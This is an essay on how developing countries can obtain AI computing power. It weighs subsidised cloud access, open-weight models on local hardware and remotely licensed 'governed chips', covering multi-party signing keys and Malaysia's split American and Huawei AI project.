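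According to the chapter, voucher schemes are expensive to expand, compete with other public needs and often favour start-ups and universities that already have good access. They also don't create any more chips, so the World Bank considers them a short-term measure. Vouchers are a smaller financial risk than a national data centre, though, because the government loses very little if nobody uses them.

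The United Nations gives local hardware somewhat more weight than the World Bank does. Its *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) calls it critical for countries to have a minimum of computing infrastructure, partly for national autonomy. For the poorest countries, however, it recommends only a small amount of local capacity, supplemented by the cloud and paid for with public money, charity or aid. Neither institution advises a low-income country to build a large AI data centre, and a university cluster of a few dozen chips would fit both sets of advice.

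### Subsidised and shared chips in practice

India has the largest scheme of this kind in the developing world. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. Under it, private companies own and run the chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. By early 2026 the companies had committed more than 38,000 GPUs, and users could rent each one for about 65 rupees (a little over 70 US cents) an hour. That is less than the $1.07 hardware cost in the earlier example. Without a 40% subsidy the price would be about $1.20, which is still very low for a modern chip, although the pool includes cheaper models as well as H100s.

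The scheme shows that a government can lower prices without building anything itself. It also illustrates the World Bank's concern about who benefits. In 2025 the government allotted 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of the eventual pool, to a single start-up, Sarvam, for six months to build an Indian language model. But a large model needs thousands of chips at once, so a country that wants one has to favour some developers over others. Few countries could copy the scheme, because India has a big domestic market and many companies able to bid.

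African projects are smaller and mostly commercial. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and about 12,000 more over the following years in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even if all of them arrive, the five countries together will have less than a third as many chips as the Armenian project. Politicians are interested too. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes how AI was the main topic of a summit in Nairobi in May, and how governments that used to discuss AI ethics and start-ups now discuss regional computing capacity.

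Public funding for AI in Africa is still at an early stage. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). They still have to raise most of the money from others. The same month, UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, signed a partnership that lists better access to computing power as a priority (Whitehead 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*).

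A global fund is further off. A UN advisory body recommended one in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva (2026). At Armenia's cost per chip, $3 billion would buy 37,500 GPUs, about as many as India's scheme already has. The fund would probably buy far fewer, because it is also supposed to pay for skills and data.

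Countries can also pool computing power. The *World Development Report 2026* suggests that neighbours harmonise their rules on data and privacy so that one data centre can serve them all. Estonia keeps backups of its most important data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it retains legal control. African countries could put a shared cluster in the country with the best power supply and treat each member's section as that member's territory.

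Pooling would make governed chips more attractive. A shared centre can keep its chips in use, and inspectors have only one site to visit. A regional verification body could count the chips for the exporter and tell members whether each member got its fair share of computing time.

### Open-weight models on ordinary hardware

The main alternative that needs no governed chips is to download an open-weight model and run it on whatever machines are available. Whether this works depends mostly on memory. The computer has to hold all of the model's weights, and engineers can compress each weight to about half a byte with a modest loss of quality:

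memory needed = number of weights × 0.5 bytes

For each token, the chip also has to read every weight the model uses to produce it. A gaming card that reads 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a second can therefore produce at most 250 tokens a second for one user from a 4 GB model. The table applies these rules to several sizes. Real systems need extra memory for the conversation and run more slowly.

| Model size | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
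|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | A good laptop or an ordinary gaming card |
| 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Two such cards, or one older A100 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 336 GB | At least five data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each |

A gaming card, as in the second row, would probably be enough for the 5,000 nurses. If it produces 2,000 tokens a second when answering many questions at once, it would need to run for about three and a half hours a day, and a second card could cover busy periods and breakdowns. The two machines might cost $10,000, and the clinics could keep using them if the internet failed.

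Adapting the model is also cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A ministry would need 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to adapt a model with 8 billion weights to a billion tokens of Swahili medical text. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could finish in 33 hours, for about $100 in rent. Collecting the text and paying nurses to check the answers would cost far more.

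This supports the World Bank's view that most developing countries should concentrate on "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work even on basic phones. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said these countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. Gomes treats the lack of computing infrastructure as the first barrier, because large-scale training is impossible without it. Both can be right, since Gill is talking about using AI and Gomes about building it. The economic case for governed chips is therefore much stronger for a country with a good reason to train large models.

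Some countries may have a reason to train their own models from scratch. A World Bank official told The National (2026) that models trained this way on local languages now do better in those languages than some other models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, takes DeepSeek-V3 as a realistic target and assumes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, training would take about 2.1 million H100-hours, or 43 days on 2,000 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost a little over $6 million, though failed attempts, data and salaries could multiply the total. Brazil could afford that, and it could rent the chips abroad if it was willing to have the model trained there.

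*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027. It also estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's best. Such a model may be good enough for a clinic's question-and-answer service, but it may not be enough to defend a power grid against attackers using the latest one. Neither open weights nor a few thousand governed chips would close that gap.

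A country that relies on open models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. The *World Development Report 2026* finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If companies stopped releasing them, countries could keep using the old ones but would fall further behind each year. Governed chips would then be more valuable, because training a replacement would need a lot of computing power. However, a ministry can cheaply save copies of the models available today. Even DeepSeek-V3 fits on a single ordinary hard disk, and the copy would still be useful if the ministry later obtained the chips to run it.

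## Sovereignty over chips that others can monitor or disable

Nobody abroad can take back a saved copy of a model, but a country's control of the chips that run it may be less secure. The political half of the fourth premise is that governed chips would give a country more control over its AI than the alternatives would. "Sovereignty" is too broad a term to test this claim, because a government can have final authority over one matter and none over another. Control over compute can be divided into the power to observe how chips are used, the power to stop them, and the power to set the rules for their use.

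Different people can hold the powers to monitor a data centre, shut it down and decide who may rent its servers. For example, an inspector can read the customer list without being able to shut the data centre down, and a technician can unplug a server but has no authority to decide who may rent it.

### Who holds each power

The table covers five ways a developing country might get compute. "Stop" means interrupting chips that are already running, not refusing to sell new ones. A host government can also stop any machine on its own territory, by sending the police if necessary.

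| Case | Who can observe | Who else can stop the chips | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud region | The operator, and its home government with a warrant | The operator, or its home government through the operator | The operator and its home government, plus the host government if the machines are local |
| National data centre with ordinary US chips | The owner and the host government | The owner | The host government, though US law still covers resale and some foreign customers |
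| Governed chips verified from abroad | The owner, the host government and a foreign verifier | The owner and, if the chips need licences, whoever signs them abroad | The exporter, with the host government free to add rules |
| Governed chips verified regionally | The owner, the host government and the regional body, which reports to the exporter | The owner and, if the chips need licences, whoever holds the signing keys | Member states decide how checks work, and the exporter decides whether the results are good enough |
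| Chinese chips | The owner and the host government, plus Huawei if it services the machines | The owner | The host government, within Chinese export rules and US claims over the chips |

When a country replaces ordinary American chips with governed ones, foreigners keep every power they already had and gain at least some ability to observe. Regional verification returns part of that ability to the region. On political grounds alone, a country that can freely buy ordinary chips should therefore buy those.

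A foreign cloud operator already holds all three powers over a ministry that rents from it. A governed chip in the ministry's own building would be an improvement if it only recorded its use and proved facts about itself, since nobody abroad could switch it off. If the chip needed a licence from abroad, the ministry would mostly be replacing one foreign party that could cut off its computing with another.

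Location checks alone reveal fairly little. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill of that name, says companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Its point about privacy is reasonable, but many of the companies would be American, so a Malaysian operator would still be reporting to foreigners.

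Cutting off cloud customers has a recent precedent, at least for models. In July 2026, State Department official Jacob Helberg defended brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The curbs applied to models rather than chips, and they would not have affected a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines.

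### A new lever for exporters

The main political objection to governed chips is that they would extend an exporting country's power to chips already sold abroad. If the United States falls out with Kenya today, it can refuse to license the next shipment, but it has no direct way to stop the ordinary Nvidia chips in a Nairobi hospital. If those chips needed a fresh American licence every 90 days, American officials could stop them by not renewing it.

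A government that can disable another country's chips might gain influence without ever doing so. A health minister who knows that 2,000 hospital chips depend on a signature from Washington has a reason to be careful about buying Huawei equipment or voting against the United States at the UN. This effect would be hard to detect, because nobody has to make a threat.

Gomes considers it an advantage that the constraints built into governed chips would bind even adversaries who use them. But the same constraints would apply to a friendly hospital that bought the chips. Gomes also expects the three starting rules to expand as trust develops. One possible addition, listed among the responses to misuse, is a cap on how much unattested computing a chip can do. A country that accepted governed chips for simple record-keeping could therefore face tighter limits later on hardware it had already bought.

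For military and other sensitive sites, Gomes suggests licences that chips can check offline, accepting weaker enforcement in exchange for more sovereignty. This protects a ministry if its internet connection fails, but whoever signs the licences could still refuse to sign the next one.

The best reply to the objection is that the ability to disable chips remotely might make the sale possible, because an official who can stop a chip later has less reason to refuse it now. Suppose a ministry has a 60% chance of getting ordinary chips that would run for four years, which gives an expected 2.4 years of use. Chips that can be disabled remotely raise its chance to 90%, but each year begins with a 5% risk that somebody abroad disables them permanently. The expected use is then about 3.2 years. Ordinary chips become the better choice only if the yearly risk exceeds about 16%.

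These probabilities are invented, and the calculation counts every lost year as equally bad. That is roughly right for a university, but at a hospital a sudden shutdown could do far more harm than never having had the chips, because doctors and nurses would have come to rely on them. A shutdown would also be most likely during a dispute with the exporter, when replacements would be hardest to find.

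### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China raised a version of this objection in late July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to get into a system or control it) in the H20. Nvidia designed this data-centre chip for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits, and Washington had recently agreed to let sales resume. The regulator published no technical evidence with the accusation.

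Nvidia publicly answered, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" (quoted by CAIS Action Fund). Its commercial position was delicate because the US government agreed in August to allow H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Gomes.

The Chinese accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had a back door, because China had a commercial reason to raise doubts. Huawei competes with Nvidia there. But Nvidia's denial can't fully reassure a foreign buyer, because most of the chip's firmware is secret. Chips with an official mechanism for restricting them would make this problem worse, because a buyer would have to trust that only authorised people can use the mechanism and that they will use it only for the agreed purposes.

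According to the text quoted by CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require kill switches or geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places). The group claims that the bill forbids kill switches altogether, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticises the bill, notes that officials would still have to assess ways to slow or disable chips.

In June, Representative Huizenga submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would direct the US Commerce Department to clarify how the rules apply in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, and to allow flexibility where those laws require it. This would give foreign law some weight, but the Commerce Department would decide how much.

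### Approval by several parties

If governed chips need licences, several safeguards could make the power to stop them harder to abuse. The most important is to require several parties to sign any order. For example, the US government, Nvidia, the regional verification body, the host government and a panel of civil-society groups could each hold one key, and an order would take effect only if at least three of them signed it.

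Ten different groups of three could then act:

| Who signs | Number of such groups |
|---|---|
| The US government, Nvidia and any one of the others | 3 |
| Either the US government or Nvidia, with two of the others | 6 |
| The regional body, the host government and the civil-society panel | 1 |

An order needs approval from three of the five parties, so any three can block it. The US government and Nvidia can't stop the chips by themselves. But Nvidia has to obey American law, so in a crisis the US government might control both keys and need only one more. If each of the other three parties had a 20% chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 49%.

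Requiring four signatures would cut that chance to about 10%, because two of the three would have to give in. However, the right number depends on what the signatures are for:

| Signatures required | Fewest parties that can pass an order | Fewest parties that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

Requiring signatures from four of the five parties protects a country well if the signatures are needed to stop its chips. If the chips instead need a signed renewal every 90 days, the same rule lets the US government and Nvidia stop them by refusing to sign. A country that wants its chips to keep running should ask for a high threshold for stopping them and a low one for renewing their licences. If stopping took four signatures and renewing took two, it would take four parties to stop the chips, whether by signing a stop order or by refusing to renew.

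An exporter would dislike this arrangement for the same reason, because a host government that helped move chips to a military laboratory could keep renewing the licences with the help of one sympathetic party. The exporter might then conclude that the licences were useless and sell fewer chips. A compromise could require three signatures for both decisions in most data centres and give hospitals the stronger protection.

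Key holders can also stop functioning, as AFRINIC's board did. If this happened to two of the five, the other three would all have to agree on every decision. The rules should therefore cover how key holders are replaced and what happens to the chips in the meantime.

These safeguards don't protect against whoever controls the firmware. The chip counts signatures with software, and a chipmaker that could replace that software by itself might remove the count. Firmware updates would need the same joint approval as orders to stop the chips, or Nvidia could bypass that approval.

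### Public logs, expiry dates and civil society

A public log would record every order to disable chips, who signed it and why. The chips could refuse any order without proof that it was in the log, so nobody could secretly disable one hospital's machines. Exporters would object to warning smugglers that an order was coming, so the log could seal the details for a few weeks while still showing that an order existed.

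Restrictions as well as licences should have expiry dates, so that the chips return to normal unless somebody renews the restriction. With a 30-day limit on any order to slow the chips, a temporary measure would not become permanent just because officials forgot about it or could not agree to lift it.

Seats for civil society on the panel matter because the host government may also abuse its powers. A ministry might use records collected for export checks to identify the university that trained a model critical of the president. Patient groups or university associations could object, and might hold a key themselves. This protection is weak where the government decides which groups may exist. A regional body could choose the panel from several member states, although neighbouring governments sometimes share an interest in suppressing critics.

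### What the exporter can still refuse

Even a perfect key scheme would protect only the chips already in the country. The exporter could still refuse the next shipment, and the manufacturer could stop repairs and software updates. Nvidia did not need anyone's signature when it reportedly told server makers in November 2026 to halt deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries.

The loss of repairs might be manageable. At the American failure rate mentioned earlier, a data centre with 2,000 chips would need about 45 replacements over five years. It could buy them in advance for $1.35 million, at $30,000 each.

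New shipments are much harder to replace. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a data centre that received no new chips would see its share of that power fall to about 6% of its original level after three years. This would be disastrous for a national laboratory trying to stay near the frontier, but would hardly affect a hospital whose model already answers nurses' questions well enough.

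Without software updates, the chips would keep running, but security flaws would accumulate and new models might not work on them. Nvidia could also revoke the chips' certificates, which would make genuine chips fail attestation. If the chips' licences depended on passing attestation, even a regional body that wanted to renew them would have to change its rules first. Member states could ask for long support contracts and the right to run old software, but American export law would take precedence over any contract with an American company.

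### Malaysia's national AI project

Malaysia has tested how much choice a country has when it can pay for its own system. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek would supply a model. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warned that "the full Chinese stack is here", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Teo's office then retracted the remarks about Huawei without explanation. The US government, in a dispute with China, had just softened its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips by removing the words "anywhere in the world".

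That October the two countries signed a trade agreement that would have given the United States much more influence over Malaysia's rules. The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) required Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, if the United States judged that Malaysia was cooperating on security, it "may" take this into account in its export controls, but the agreement did not guarantee Malaysia easier access to chips.

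Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified the agreement, which met strong domestic opposition. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff powers on which the agreement rested, and the next month Malaysia's trade minister declared that it no longer applied. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported at the time that the agreement's legal status was unclear because neither government had given formal written notice.

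Malaysia's government had set aside 2 billion ringgit ($480–494 million, depending on the exchange rate) for a national AI system. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages the project, which should keep sensitive government data in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that no foreign government had openly preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones before. Malaysia had not signed anything, and it was unclear how many chips it wanted. The Ascend 910C was not Huawei's newest design.

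In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in a phone call that Washington wanted American companies to take part, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Rubio compared the project with Malaysia's 5G mobile network, in which the government had included Huawei alongside the Swedish company Ericsson. He argued that American companies should share in Malaysia's AI since Chinese companies could share in its telecoms.

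The American role became public on 18 November, when Trump and Anwar announced their cooperation. The United States indicated that it would provide $50 million in financing, plus training and technical help, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). Stan (2026) cautions in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several of the technology deals from Trump's Asian trip were intentions or offers, not signed contracts. The new US licence requirement for Malaysian buyers took effect on 19 November.

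On 9 December Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. A Chinese-language summary by the news site ifeng adds that IBM would lead the American group, which would include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and that US chip restrictions would not affect this system. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but planned to accept it because of the $50 million. They had designed a single platform for all government data, including classified data, and now had to work out how two systems would operate together and which data each would hold.

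The details of Rubio's call and Malaysia's reaction come from unnamed sources, and the plan could change. If the account is right, Malaysia had more freedom in 2026 than in 2025, when it withdrew its Huawei announcement almost at once. This time it kept the Chinese system, but it had to redesign a project it was funding itself, after a foreign government offered about a tenth of the cost.

Verification would not have prevented this, because Rubio was asking for American companies to have a share of the project. Regional inspectors could have confirmed the location of every Nvidia chip in Malaysia without meeting that request.

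### Two suppliers or two dependencies

Having two suppliers makes a country more independent if either can take over from the other. Suppose each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, regardless of what the other does. With one supplier, the government has a 5% chance of losing its system. If it splits its data between two suppliers and neither system can run the other's work, the chance of losing some services rises to nearly 10%. If each can run all the essential services, the chance of losing those falls to 0.25%.

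The last figure assumes the two withdrawals are independent, which is doubtful. A crisis between the United States and China could make both governments press Malaysia to choose. The American companies might leave because the Chinese system had become too important, or the reverse.

To pay for a proper backup, Malaysia could divide its $480 million equally between two systems. If the American $50 million went to the American system, the two would cost $240 million and $290 million. Each could do roughly half as much as the original platform, or somewhat more, if capacity rises in line with cost. Either one might be able to run tax collection and hospital records in an emergency, but not everything. The government would also need copies of essential data in both places and software that runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Open-weight models would help with the software, since a ministry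 could adapt the same model to each system.

The hardest part might be getting the suppliers to agree. The US government is unlikely to want classified data from an American-built system copied to Huawei machines. Without such copies, though, each supplier could cut Malaysia off from the data held only on its system.

An imperfect alternative still has some value. IBM may offer better terms if Malaysia can expand the Chinese system instead, and Huawei has the same incentive. Malaysia can bargain this way only because both powers want its business. A country with 40 chips would pay for a second supplier and gain little influence over either.

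### Ownership, choice and the power to write rules

People who want full ownership see the Malaysian case as a warning against relying on anyone else. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) reports that Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, considers AI too consequential to import because it shapes how people think. In Aliran's *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026), the Malaysian writer Kua Kia Soong asks whether the country is hosting data centres without gaining much from them. Officials have approved 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment, nearly 200 times the budget of the national AI project. Local owners and engineers could keep machines running after a foreign partner left and find problems that an outside supplier preferred to hide.

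Owning data, skills, models and buildings is a much more convincing goal than owning the whole supply chain, which even the United States doesn't own. Electricity can also be a limit. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* from the South African Institute of International Affairs, a think tank.

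Others think the freedom to choose and switch is enough. Anthony calls this "AI agency" and recommends that governments spend their money on reducing the dependence that would hurt them most. Singapore, for example, found that commercial models served speakers of Southeast Asian languages badly, so it invested in language data and expertise and was willing to train models in data centres abroad. This approach costs less than owning everything and suits countries that mainly want useful services.

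A choice that exists on paper may be impossible to use. A ministry that would need two years to move its records can't credibly threaten to leave its provider next month. A government can check whether it could switch by running an essential service on the backup system for a week each year. Governed chips would pass a similar test if their owner could reject a new rule and keep using the chips under the old one. The owner would have no real choice if rejecting the rule caused the chips' licence to expire.

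SAIIA agrees that sovereignty means choosing one's dependencies, but argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms. This explains much of what happens in a foreign cloud region, and why a country can pass data-protection laws and AI strategies without gaining much control. SAIIA notes that 29 countries founded a Chinese-initiated AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, and that more than 80 endorsed a declaration in New Delhi on wider access to compute. Such initiatives have created room for other rules, but SAIIA writes that "none has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

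However, owning machines is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing rules. The European Union owns few of the machines, but it regulates American AI companies because they want customers in its large market. A supplier's government can also keep influence after a sale. Malaysian companies own data centres full of Nvidia chips and still need American licences to expand them.

Most developing countries have markets too small to bargain with alone. SAIIA thinks collective bargaining is more realistic than a common set of rules for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa. ASEAN's members could bargain together over the terms for governed chips, including who holds the signing keys and how long support must last. They would be in a stronger position before buying the chips than afterwards, when their hospitals and ministries depended on the licences.
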